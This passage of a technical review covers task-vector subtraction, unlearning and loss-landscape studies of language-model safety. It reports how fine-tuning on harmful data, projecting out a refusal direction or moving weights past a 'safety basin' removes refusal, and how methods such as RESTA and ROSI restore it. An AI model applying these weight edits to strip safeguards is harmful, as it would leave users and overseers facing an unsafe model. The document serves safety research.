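| Full | 35.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Doubling the strength roughly quadrupled the accuracy losses on the two controls, CIFAR-100 (another image-recognition test) and ImageNet, as a second-order effect would. The loss on the target task grew by only about half. Beyond full strength, accuracy on the target and the controls fell at similar rates, so the edit was no longer selective. Near complete erasure, removing the last eight points of target accuracy lowered accuracy on the control by 25 points.

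Park and Cho also subtracted ordinary weight changes within a single model. This lowered the target-task score by 30.1 points, ImageNet by 1.6 and CIFAR-100 by 13.4. So although Ilharco and colleagues found only small losses on ImageNet, losses on other skills may be larger. In the same setting, the output-based edit, which flips the sign in function space, lowered the target-task score by 36.3 points, with a smaller loss on CIFAR-100 (2.7) but a larger one on ImageNet (4.2).

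### Which pairs of tasks allow it

Subtracting one skill is only useful if the others survive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove when this works for a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind language models) that sorts inputs into two classes. In their setting, each task has one direction that marks its classes, and the dot product $\alpha$ of two such directions measures how the tasks are related. It is 1 if the tasks are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they use the same evidence with the labels swapped. The edited model has the weights

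$$\theta_0 + \tau_1 + \lambda\tau_2.$$

Unlearning succeeds if the model still performs the first task well but makes many errors on the second.

For unrelated tasks, the theorem guarantees success for any $\lambda \le 0$, although the bound on the first task's error grows with $|\lambda|$. For contradictory tasks, where $\alpha$ is negative, it guarantees success for a range of negative $\lambda$. For aligned tasks, it gives no guarantee when $\lambda$ is negative, because subtracting the second task's weight change also removes evidence necessary for the first task. Safe and unsafe training on the same prompts would come closest to the contradictory case, so the theorem suggests that subtracting an unsafe weight change does not necessarily harm safe behavior.

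The guarantee for unrelated tasks includes $\lambda = 0$, where nothing has been subtracted and the model has never learned the second task. The theorem therefore shows that subtraction does little harm to the first task, but not that subtraction makes the model fail at the second.

The accompanying experiment has the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained an image model to tell odd digits from even ones. In the first task, 95 percent of the odd digits and 5 percent of the even digits were red, and the rest were green. In the second task, they varied the correlation between color and parity. A model could score 95 percent on the first task by using only color, and the table compares this color-only rule with the edited models.

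| Second task | Odd digits that are red | Second-task score of the color rule | Second-task score of the edited model | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% | 50% | 50.3% | −0.6 |
| Aligned | 90% | 90% | 90.5% | 0 |
| Contradictory | 5% | 5% | 5.0% | −1.0 |

A model that had learned only the color rule from the first task would also score 5 percent in the last row, so getting almost every answer wrong there is not enough to show a true opposite. The scores of such a model match the results in all three rows, which suggests that adding the first weight change produces most of the result and subtracting the second contributes little.

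### Is nonlinearity to blame?

One way to find out why weight changes and behavior don't reverse together is to remove the network's nonlinearity. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), whose approach Li and colleagues discuss, used a linearized model to justify task arithmetic. A linearized model replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(\theta_0+\tau) = f(\theta_0) + J\tau,$$

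where $J$ is the matrix of the outputs' derivatives. Replacing $\tau$ with $-\tau$ now reverses the change in every output exactly. If someone fine-tunes such a model and subtraction still has lopsided effects, the network's curvature can't be the cause.

Some asymmetry would remain even in a linearized model. Suppose such a model classifies two control images correctly, each by a margin of one logit. A weight change raises the margin on the first image by two and lowers it on the second by two, so the model now gets the second image wrong. Subtracting the same change from the original weights makes it get the first image wrong instead. Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent either way, although the outputs moved in opposite directions. Linearized fine-tuning can therefore test whether curvature adds to the asymmetry, but it can't ensure that accuracy changes symmetrically. Li and colleagues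 also object that the linear approximation requires impractically wide networks, so they analyze a nonlinear model directly.

### Restoring safety by subtracting harm

Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary data often weakens its safety. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to repair this with a method called RESTA, which subtracts a weight change that came from harmful training. They first made an unsafe copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on a small set of harmful questions and answers. If $\tau_{\text{harm}}$ is the resulting weight change, the repaired version of a model with weights $\theta_{\text{task}}$ is

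$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{task}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_{\text{harm}}.$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues preferred this to adding the difference between a base model and its chat version, which mixes safety with helpfulness.

They fine-tuned the chat model separately on five ordinary datasets: three of instructions (in English, Chinese and Hindi), one of programming tasks, and one of math problems. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers to 550 harmful questions.

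| Model | Unsafe answers, LoRA | Unsafe answers, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| After the subtraction | 13.2% | 4.7% |

The subtraction removed about 65 percent of the increase in unsafe answers with LoRA and 87 percent with full fine-tuning. The harmful training data came from the same 550 questions, which could have inflated these figures, but the method also worked on a separate test with different topics. On that test, the share of unsafe answers fell from 18.2 to 5.9 percent with LoRA and from 10.6 to 1.5 percent with full fine-tuning, the same as for the original chat model. Task performance changed little. The LoRA model trained on math kept its score of 26.4 percent, and the one trained on code dropped from 15.9 to 14.6 percent.

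Bhardwaj and colleagues explain this by assuming that ordinary fine-tuning moves a model partly along the harmful direction, so subtracting some of that direction cancels the unwanted part. If so, the weight changes from ordinary and harmful fine-tuning should have a clearly positive cosine. But the results could also arise if subtracting harmful training makes any model refuse more, regardless of what weakened its safety. There is slight evidence for this from a third test, where the repaired models with full fine-tuning gave unsafe answers 0.65 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the original model. The test has only 200 questions, though, so the difference is about two answers. Checking whether the repaired models also refuse more harmless questions would be more informative.

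On either explanation, adding a harmful weight change and subtracting it have at least partly opposite effects on safety, even in models that have since been trained on something else. The effects don't have to be exactly opposite for the repair to work. Subtracting half the harmful change undid most of the damage, and at that size, the effects on task performance that are the same whether the change is added or subtracted stayed small.

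### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthen refusal with a much simpler edit, called ROSI. They use a single direction in a model's activations, which runs from the average activation on harmless requests to the average on harmful ones. Earlier research had found that this direction largely controls whether chat models refuse. ROSI changes each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the model's main stream of activations:

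$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$. The added matrix has rank one, so it can only change the output along $\hat{s}$. For an input $x$, the size of the change is $\alpha(\bar{w}\cdot x)$, where $\bar{w}\cdot x$ is the average entry of the original output $Wx$. The formula doesn't guarantee that this average is positive, so the increase in refusal is an experimental result and doesn't follow from the plus sign.

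The gains were largest in models that had refused least. Yi-6B-Chat went from refusing 81.3 percent of harmful requests to 99.5 percent, and it still answered 97.7 percent of harmless ones, down from 99.6. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, went from refusing 90.4 percent of harmful requests to 99.3 percent, but it answered only 91.4 percent of harmless ones, down from 98.6. Knowledge and reasoning scores mostly changed by less than a point, with some larger losses on one reading test. The edit thus makes models safer but also makes them refuse more in general, and this general increase in refusals is substantial in small models.

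Other researchers had weakened refusal by projecting the same direction out, which means removing the part of an activation that lies along it. Projecting a direction out is not the inverse of adding it. Suppose the activation along the direction is 4 for a harmful request and 1 for a harmless one, and adding the direction raises both by 2.

| Operation | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
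| None | 4 | 1 |
| Add | 6 | 3 |
| Subtract | 2 | −1 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 |
| Add, then project out | 0 | 0 |
| Project out, then add | 2 | 2 |

Subtraction reverses addition exactly, because both keep the gap of 3 between the two requests. Subtracting enough of the direction would make both values negative, whereas projection sets both to zero and removes the gap. Adding the direction after projection raises both values equally, so the model still can't tell the requests apart along that direction. In symbols, projection multiplies an activation by $P = I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^\top$. Since $P\hat{s} = 0$, no later operation can recover the original component along $\hat{s}$ from the result alone.

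Abu Shairah and colleagues also report that ROSI restores refusal in "uncensored" models, which developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. ROSI finds the direction in the uncensored model itself, so it can work only if the fine-tuned model still represents harmful and harmless requests differently enough for the edit to amplify the difference.

### Why gradient ascent collapses, and a slower alternative

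Researchers mostly use gradient ascent for unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had been trained from scratch without certain examples. A model that learned the opposite of what those examples teach would therefore count as a failure.

Gradient ascent often goes too far and damages the model. In the image experiment above, it reduced accuracy on the target tasks to about chance, but it also cut ImageNet accuracy from 75.5 to 16.3 percent. In the toxicity experiment, none of the outputs from the model it broke counted as toxic, yet the classifier gave them an average toxicity score of 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the original model.

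Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the steady divergence described earlier. NPO is DPO without the preferred answer. It follows the same gradient as ascent on each example, but multiplies it by

$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^\beta}.$$

This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, it is about 0.02 once the answer is 100 times less likely than at the start. Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression on nearly orthogonal examples, ascent moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. Under NPO, taking ten times as many steps therefore eventually adds only a roughly fixed distance.

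They tested both methods on a Llama-2 chat model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the data, ascent came closest to the retrained model at its sixth step and then got rapidly worse. When the task was to forget 10 percent, only NPO combined with continued training on the remaining data gave a model that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the retrained one. This model gave fluent but wrong answers to questions about the forgotten authors. That is roughly what one would expect from a model never trained on them, so here a modified form of ascent came close to the result of leaving the data out.

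### When the examples share features

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that ascent often moves a model in the wrong direction, because the examples to be forgotten resemble the ones to be kept. Slowing the divergence doesn't fix this. Suppose someone deletes 1,000 randomly chosen images from a training set. A model retrained without them would classify them about as well as any other new images. By a bound in the paper, the chance that its accuracy on the deleted images differs from its accuracy on other new images by more than five points is at most 1.4 percent. Ascent instead pushes the model to fail on the deleted images, even though retraining would keep the skill needed to classify them.

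Their analysis of logistic regression shows that ascent can even move a weight in the opposite direction from retraining. Consider 1,000 examples, of which 100 are to be forgotten. One feature appears in 90 of the 900 retained examples and in 5 of the 100 others, and it always points to the correct label. With a moderate penalty on large weights (a ridge parameter of 0.01), their formulas give the following weights for that feature:

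| Training | Weight |
|---|---|
| Original, on all the data | 1.71 |
| Retraining on the retained data | 1.75 |
| Descent on retained data with ascent on the rest | 1.33 |

Retraining raises the weight slightly because the feature is more common in the remaining data. Combining descent and ascent lowers it because ascent penalizes the feature wherever it appears in the forgotten examples. Every step from 1.71 toward 1.33 moves the weight further from that of the retrained model, so even stopping early is worse than leaving the original model unchanged. With only one feature, this happens whatever the size of the forget set.

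Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also compared groups of 100 unlearned image classifiers with groups of 100 retrained ones. Most runs of ascent, with or without added training on the retained data, either hardly changed the model or broke it. In one of the better cases, some runs came closer to the retrained models without breaking the model, but they took about a quarter of the computation of full retraining to forget 0.2 percent of the data. In a separate example with two weights, ascent leads the model to a different minimum of the loss, and further training on the retained data can't bring it back.

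Sometimes the retrained model has an ability that the original lacks. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, construct data in which an easy shortcut predicts every label. A second, more complex pattern predicts the labels in most examples but is reversed and stronger in a small group, so that overall it cancels out. A model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the small group favors the complex pattern instead. Erasing alone could not turn the original model into the retrained one, because the original would still have to learn the complex pattern.

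Gradient ascent eventually recovers the right balance of features in this example because there are only two labels and the forgotten group has the pattern in reverse. Making the model worse at the reversed pattern teaches it the correct one, so flipping the sign of the loss produces something like the opposite effect. But under some conditions this takes nearly as long as retraining from scratch.

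Dolgova and colleagues tested eight practical unlearning methods on image classifiers, including one that combined gradient ascent on the forgotten data with ordinary training on the rest. They used each method to make a model forget a fifth of its training data, then froze the model's internal features and trained a new output layer on them to recognize flowers. The original model reached 89.7 percent accuracy and a model retrained without the forgotten data reached 90.3, but the ascent model reached only 84.4. Most of the methods had done well on standard unlearning tests, which measure predictions right after the change and so miss differences that appear only after further training.

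### When a single ascent step works

Under much more favorable conditions, one step of ascent can do almost exactly what retraining would. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, start from a known property of classifiers after long training: the weights approach a solution that separates the classes by as wide a margin as possible. For a linear classifier, such a solution is a weighted sum of the training examples,

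$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label (1 or −1), and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the example contributes. An ascent step on example $l$ subtracts a multiple of $y_l x_l$. If the step has the right size, it removes exactly $\lambda_l y_l x_l$ and leaves the sum over all the other examples. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, taking out one term hardly affects the predictions for the rest, and the result points in almost the same direction as the retrained classifier.

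The size of the step determines whether gradient ascent erases what the model learned or reverses it. Suppose the inputs are orthogonal and have length one, so that every $\lambda_i$ is 1. Before the step, the classifier's score for the correct label of example $l$ is 1. A step of the right size brings the score to 0, and the classifier favors neither label. A step twice as long brings it to −1, so the classifier is as confident in the wrong label as it was in the right one. Subtracting a weight change works the same way. Subtracting $\tau$ from a fine-tuned model restores the starting model, and subtracting it again gives the negated model that Ilharco and colleagues studied.

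Melamed and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker result for networks with one hidden layer. The unlearned network is close to one that meets the conditions for a wide margin on the retained examples. Any retrained network must approach those conditions too, but several networks can satisfy them, so the unlearned and retrained networks need not match.

For a network with 100 hidden units and 10 training examples, the theorem requires that no two inputs have a dot product above 0.0000025. Random inputs would typically need more than 100 billion dimensions to satisfy this. This requirement is probably stricter than necessary, since in an experiment with 10 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the calculated step size still worked better than step sizes far from it.

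The positive and negative results are compatible because they assume different relations between the examples. Melamed and colleagues' result requires almost no overlap between the forgotten example and the others, a model trained close to its widest margin, and a single step whose size depends on that example's contribution. In the failures that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues describe, the examples share features, the method takes many steps, and nobody knows in advance when to stop. Zhang and colleagues' proof about NPO limits how fast a model diverges, but it also assumes nearly orthogonal examples, so it doesn't address shared features.

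Safety training resembles the unfavorable case. Refusals tend to share their wording, and harmful requests share the features a model uses to recognize them. Gradient ascent on a few refusals would therefore weaken many others, and ascent on a few unsafe answers would affect the helpful answers that resemble them.

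## Experiments along the path between safe and unsafe weights

Subtracting a weight change jumps from one model to another in a single edit. Researchers can also build the models in between and test each one, to see whether behavior changes gradually or suddenly and whether anything breaks on the way. Linear interpolation mixes the weights of two models, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, in the same proportion everywhere:

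$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B$$

The first model is at $t=0$ and the second is at $t=1$. Values outside this range extend the line past one of its ends, which is called extrapolation. If $\theta_A$ is a starting model and $\theta_B$ a fine-tuned one, $t=-1$ gives the negated model described earlier.

### Loss barriers

A loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along a path exceeds the corresponding mixture of the losses at its two ends:

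$$\max_{t}\;\Big[L(\theta(t)) - \big((1-t)L(\theta_A)+tL(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

Two trained models are mode connected if some path between them has almost no barrier, and linearly connected if the straight path does.

A simple example is a model that multiplies its input by the product $uv$ of two weights and should return the input unchanged, with the loss $(uv-1)^2$. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss and compute the same function, like two LoRA changes that differ in the sign of both matrices. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. A curved path can't lower the barrier, because $u$ has to pass through zero to get from 1 to −1, and the loss is 1 whenever $u$ is zero.

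With a second pair of weights, a curved path can avoid the barrier. If the model multiplies its input by $u_1v_1+u_2v_2$, and the second pair is zero at both ends, the straight path still has a barrier of 1. But if $u_1=v_1=\cos\varphi$ and $u_2=v_2=\sin\varphi$, the sum is 1 for every angle $\varphi$, so the loss stays at zero as $\varphi$ goes from 0 to 180 degrees and the weights move from one end to the other. The second pair keeps the sum at 1 while the first passes through zero and changes sign. Large networks have far more room for such paths.

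A loss barrier is harder to define between safe and unsafe models because they minimize different losses. An unsafe model predicts safe answers badly, so its loss on them is high. One can measure the barrier on ordinary text, which both models predict well, or plot a behavior such as refusal along the path. The two methods can give very different results for the same path.

### Curved paths, straight paths and shared origins

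Garipov et al. (2018) and Draxler et al. (2018) found that simple curves of low loss connect separately trained image classifiers. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the minimum-energy paths from this early work as essentially flat in both training and test loss. Frankle et al. (2020) found that copies of a network can end up connected by a straight path of low loss if they share the early part of their training. Neyshabur et al. (2020) found such a straight path between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, with loss measured on the pretraining data.

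Language models without a shared origin do have barriers on the straight path. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small GPT-2 models, with about 30 million weights each, on five text datasets. Even after matching the models' internal units, they found a barrier of 0.26 to 0.45 on the straight path between models trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam. A path with one bend lowered the barrier to 0.04 to 0.06. A barrier of 0.45 multiplies perplexity by about 1.6, and one of 0.05 multiplies it by about 1.05. Safe and unsafe versions of one chat model share all their pretraining, so the barriers between them are probably smaller, but these experiments didn't test that. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes mode connectivity in generative models as largely unexplored.

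Two models can also perform a task equally well by different means. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained one classifier on images with a small added box whose position revealed the correct label, and another on images without boxes. The first relied on the box and the second on the pictured object. Curved paths between the two classifiers kept the loss low, but straight paths did not, even after the researchers reordered the hidden units to match.

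Lubana and colleagues then fine-tuned box-reliant classifiers on clean images. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. In one test, 60 percent of the original training images had boxes. After fine-tuning at a medium rate, the model classified 75.7 percent of clean images correctly, but when the box appeared over a random picture, it gave the class indicated by the box 83.4 percent of the time. They also tried a method that rewards both a loss barrier between the new and old weights and similar internal features for images with and without boxes. This lowered the 83.4 percent to 8.75 percent, about what guessing among ten classes would give, while the model classified 74.1 percent of clean images correctly.

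Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two models, the models must use different mechanisms. But models connected by such a path can also use different mechanisms. In linear regression, for example, every point on the line between two exact solutions is also an exact solution, even if the two use different features. A straight low-loss path between a safe and an unsafe model would therefore be consistent with them sharing most of their mechanisms, but would not prove it.

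### Walking along a safety change

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) moved a model's weights along the straight line from their values before safety training to their values after it, and then further in the same direction. They worked mostly in an artificial language, where they could control exactly what counted as unsafe. Each input combines an operation with something to apply it to, as in "design a bicycle". Neither part is unsafe alone. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is recounting the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is unsafe.

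They first trained a transformer with about three million weights to carry out the operations. They then safety-trained it to give a fixed "null" output for unsafe combinations and to keep following the safe ones. They compared SFT, DPO and an unlearning method that combines SFT on the wanted outputs with gradient ascent on the unwanted ones. After training with any of the three methods, the models carried out at least 98.6 percent of safe instructions correctly on ordinary inputs and gave the null output for at least 99.6 percent of unsafe ones.

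In the later feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the weight change responded strongly to the internal representations of unsafe inputs and hardly at all to those of safe inputs. Its output lay mostly in directions that the original layer did not use. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training, succeeded when their representations resembled those of safe inputs, so the change barely responded to them.

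Jain and colleagues then scaled the change up and down:

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

The experiments used ten values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.5. As $\alpha$ rose, the representations of safe and unsafe inputs moved steadily apart. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 made the SFT model harder to jailbreak with little loss on safe inputs, but the DPO and unlearning models did not benefit. Straight paths also connected models made safe by different methods, and jailbreaks gradually succeeded less often along the path from the SFT model to the unlearning model. Adding a weight change learned with one of the stronger methods also improved the SFT model's safety, so the methods seem to have moved the weights in related directions.

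The evidence from real language models is weaker. Jain and colleagues moved the weights of Llama-2 7B from the base version to the chat version and somewhat beyond, and again found that safe and unsafe representations moved apart. But the developer never released a version trained to follow instructions without safety training, so this path combines the effects of both kinds of training. The test also measured distances between representations, not whether the model refused.

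The change is selective, which may explain why moving back along the path undoes safety without producing its opposite. Suppose the change acts only on unsafe requests, so that the log-odds of refusing are $-4 + 8\alpha$ for an unsafe request and $-4$ for a safe one.

| $\alpha$ | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99.97% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
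| −1 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Moving $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 lowers the refusal rate on unsafe requests by 96 points. Moving it from 0 to −1 lowers the rate by less than 2 more points, because it is already near zero. No value of $\alpha$ produces the opposite of the safe model, which would refuse safe requests and answer unsafe ones, because changing $\alpha$ does not affect how the model responds to safe requests.

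Jain and colleagues did not test negative values, and a real network could respond to them less predictably. The layers they studied feed into a function called GELU, which passes large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If safety training raises one unit's input from 0 to 4, its output rises from 0 to about 4. Reversing the change would lower the input to −4 but leave the output at about 0.

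### Gradual loss, sudden loss of refusal

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, also interpolated between the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B, but they measured refusals. They gave each intermediate model 80 harmful requests and searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. The chat model was much safer than the base model. Models along a stretch of the path around the chat model were just as safe, even though a little fine-tuning can remove the chat model's safety. The search also counted some of the base model's answers as refusals because, when given requests in the chat model's format, the base model repeated the safety instructions included in that format.

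When Peng and colleagues moved the weights of four chat models in random directions, safety stayed constant up to some distance and then dropped abruptly. They call the constant region a "safety basin", a term the AsFT paper later adapted. Llama-2 still wrote fluently well past the edge of the basin before its text became incoherent, so its loss of refusal wasn't simply a general breakdown.

The sample answers include some from Llama-2 after its weights were moved both ways along one random direction. After a move of −0.25, relative to the size of each layer's weights, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem and complied with a harmful request. After a move of +0.25, it refused the harmful request but said the arithmetic problem was unclear. Two answers per model are only anecdotal evidence, but they illustrate how equal and opposite moves can damage different abilities.

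The edge of the basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues score a model's safety across nearby weights from 0 to 100. One version of Mistral 7B scored 74.1 with the default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 20.8 without it. Whether a path looks safe may therefore depend on the prompt used to test it.

Peng and colleagues also scanned a plane through three sets of weights: the Llama-2 chat model, a version fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and a version fine-tuned on those examples plus 100 safe ones. The model trained only on harmful examples left the basin and complied with all 80 requests, while the one trained on the mixture stayed inside and remained safe. They conclude that safety survives fine-tuning as long as the model stays within the basin. This is nearly true by definition, since the basin is the region where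 models scored as safe.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scanned along the weight changes from actual fine-tuning runs. Along the direction of a very short harmful run on Qwen2.5-7B, safety collapsed quickly while scores for math, coding and general knowledge held up. The step-like edges appeared mainly in tests that score a model's written answers, while scores on likelihood-based tests changed smoothly.

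A smooth change in log-odds can produce a sudden change in behavior. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a harmful request fall evenly from 4 at the safe end of a path to −4 at the unsafe end, and the model always gives its more likely answer. The model then refuses at every point before the midpoint and complies at every point after it.

| Position $t$ | Log-odds of refusing | Loss on the refusal | Answer |
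|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.02 | refuses |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.13 | refuses |
| 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.65 | refuses |
| 0.51 | −0.08 | 0.73 | complies |
| 1 | −4 | 4.02 | complies |

By the formula above, this path has no barrier. The loss halfway along is 0.69, below the 2.02 average of the losses at the two ends. Yet the model switches from refusing to complying between 0.49 and 0.51 of the way along. If many requests switch at about the same point, the refusal rate drops abruptly there. An average over mostly ordinary text would hide even the difference in loss between the two ends. If one example in a thousand is a harmful request, a rise of 4 in the loss on that example adds only 0.004 to the average.

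Chen and colleagues argue that such thresholds can't fully explain the basins, because the wording of answers often changes inside a basin while the final answer stays correct. Peng and colleagues found basins only for safety and saw Llama-2's scores on three academic subjects change gradually. Chen and colleagues, who used mostly newer models and different tests, also found basins for math, coding and general knowledge.

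Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee for a model with random noise added to its weights. It covers every direction, so it applies to both a weight change and its negative. For Qwen2.5-7B, with noise of 0.003 per weight and a safety score of 90 percent, their formula guarantees that the score stays above 50 percent for any further weight change shorter than about 0.004. The noise itself has a total length of roughly 250 because it combines small changes to seven billion weights. A first step of Adam with a learning rate of 0.00002 has a length of about 1.7, so a single training step can leave the guaranteed region.

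### What remains after ordinary fine-tuning

If fine-tuning leaves most of a model's safety mechanisms intact, a small change to the weights may be enough to restore safe behavior. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* tests this by comparing three chat models before and after training on ordinary instructions. It records the loss of both versions on each example in a dataset and computes the correlation between the two sets of losses. The correlations were between 0.85 and 0.995 on harmful content and ranged from −0.47 to 0.86 on other kinds of text.

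The paper concludes from this that safe behavior has moved rather than disappeared. But a correlation ignores any shift that affects all examples equally, so it would still be 1 if every harmful text became much more likely by the same factor. In addition, the harmful dataset consists of requests, so the loss may reflect how well a model predicts the requests rather than whether it refuses them.

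The same paper maps the loss on small grids around each version of Llama-3 8B. The pattern of curvature differed between the two versions by 1.46 percent for harmful content and 20.37 percent for general instructions. The grids cover only the area around each model, so they don't show the loss along a path between the two. The difference score also uses the absolute value of a correlation, so a landscape with its curvature exactly inverted would count as identical to the original.

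Evidence from models' internal representations supports the idea more directly. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 138 fine-tuned models, 84 of which complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. Linear classifiers trained on the aligned models' activations to recognize harmful requests could still distinguish them from harmless ones when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned models. The models seem to have kept the distinction but acted on it less often.

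A repair then needs to strengthen the model's response to harmful requests, but it doesn't have to reverse the weight changes that weakened that response. The method in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* searches for a small weight change that raises the loss on harmful examples while raising the loss on useful tasks by at most 0.1. It reduced harmful responses without returning the model to its old weights.

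Behavior can also vary greatly depending on the path taken between the same two models. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weight matrices from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts. Transplanting all the feed-forward layers restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as transplanting all the attention layers. But adding more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusal, even though transplanting every block would give the fully aligned model. Refusal could therefore rise, fall and rise again as the weights are replaced piece by piece.

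### Three models and the lines between them

Opposite training involves three sets of weights: the starting model, the safe version and the unsafe version. Low-loss straight paths might connect every pair, but this wouldn't put all three on one line. They could just as well form the corners of a triangle. If the two weight changes have the same length $r$ and cosine similarity $c$, the distance from the starting model to the line between the other two is

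$$r\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

This distance is zero only when $c=-1$. At a right angle it is $0.71\,r$, so the straight path from the unsafe model to the safe one never comes close to the starting model.

The test proposed earlier split each weight change into a part common to both runs, a part that reverses, and noise. The midpoint of the path is the average of the safe and unsafe models. Averaging cancels the part that reverses and keeps all of the common part, along with some noise, so comparing the midpoint with the starting model would show what the two runs changed in the same way. If both runs made answers shorter, for example, the midpoint model would probably give shorter answers than the starting model, even if it refused equally often. None of the scans described here include this comparison, because none contain a safe-only and an unsafe-only version trained from the same start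 on the same prompts.

Training may not find a low-loss path even when one exists. In the example with four weights, the model at (1, 1, 0, 0) has zero loss, so its gradient is zero and training never moves it, although a path of zero loss leads to (−1, −1, 0, 0). Zhang and colleagues found their bent paths between GPT-2 models by optimizing the position of the bend with both ends already known, but someone trying to make an unsafe model safe again usually doesn't have the safe weights.

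Without those weights, realignment has to follow the gradient of the available safe examples. It may reach a different safe model, or it may stop as soon as the model fits those examples. Lubana and colleagues' classifiers learned to label clean images while still relying on the box. A realigned model could likewise learn to refuse its training prompts while keeping much of what made it unsafe.

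## How behavior differs after training on opposite answers to the same prompts

Unlike the angle between weight changes, behavioral tests can show which requests each kind of training affects and what it makes worse elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues, who built the MisQA dataset, ran the broadest comparison of this kind. They weakened the safety of four chat models with each of six fine-tuning methods, then tried to restore it in two of the models with the same six methods. Four of the methods, including LoRA, use SFT, and the other two, including DPO, use preference pairs.

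### Removing and restoring safety

DPO was the most effective method for restoring safety in most cases, but it was much weaker at removing it. The most effective method for removing safety combines a preference comparison with ordinary SFT on the preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. The unsafe answers in MisQA give a model specific text to imitate, and the rejected answers are templated refusals, which are easy to make less likely. Safety datasets are more varied, so a model trained to imitate their answers may pick up the wording, while one trained only to compare answers may learn the underlying preference.

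The explanation is plausible, but the data changed along with the direction of training, so either could have changed the ranking. Zhang and colleagues mainly restored safety with two preference datasets rather than MisQA, and the preferred answers in these only had to be less harmful than the rejected ones. When they restored Llama 3.1 with the method that had been best at removing safety, the choice of data made a large difference. HH-RLHF, one of the two preference datasets, reduced unsafe answers only from 74 to 63 percent in the first round, while MisQA with its labels swapped worked best of all the datasets they tried. They didn't test DPO on the swapped data, so using the same data in both directions might have produced the same ranking of methods.

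The data may also explain why attempts to restore safety sometimes reduced it. Gemma 2 originally gave unsafe answers to only 2 percent of the test questions, and most methods barely raised that figure. When Zhang and colleagues then gave these mostly safe models safety training, three methods made them less safe. All three train a model to imitate the preferred answers. DPO, which only compares answers, was not among them.

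If some of the preferred answers were unsafe, imitating them would make a very unsafe model safer and a very safe model less safe. By one count, 82 percent of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe. The share was probably lower in the sample Zhang and colleagues used, since training on that sample made Llama 3.1 considerably safer. But even a modest share could make a model less safe if only 2 percent of its answers were unsafe to begin with.

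### Different models, similar results

Removing safety also made the models more alike. Llama 3.1, GLM-4 and Mistral originally gave unsafe answers to 35, 25 and 53 percent of the questions. After training with one of the SFT methods, all three gave unsafe answers to between 74 and 78 percent. They also had nearly the same profile across ten categories of harm, although their original profiles were quite different. Training on a different unsafe dataset produced a different profile. The models also resembled each other after safety training, and their shared profile depended on the safety data.

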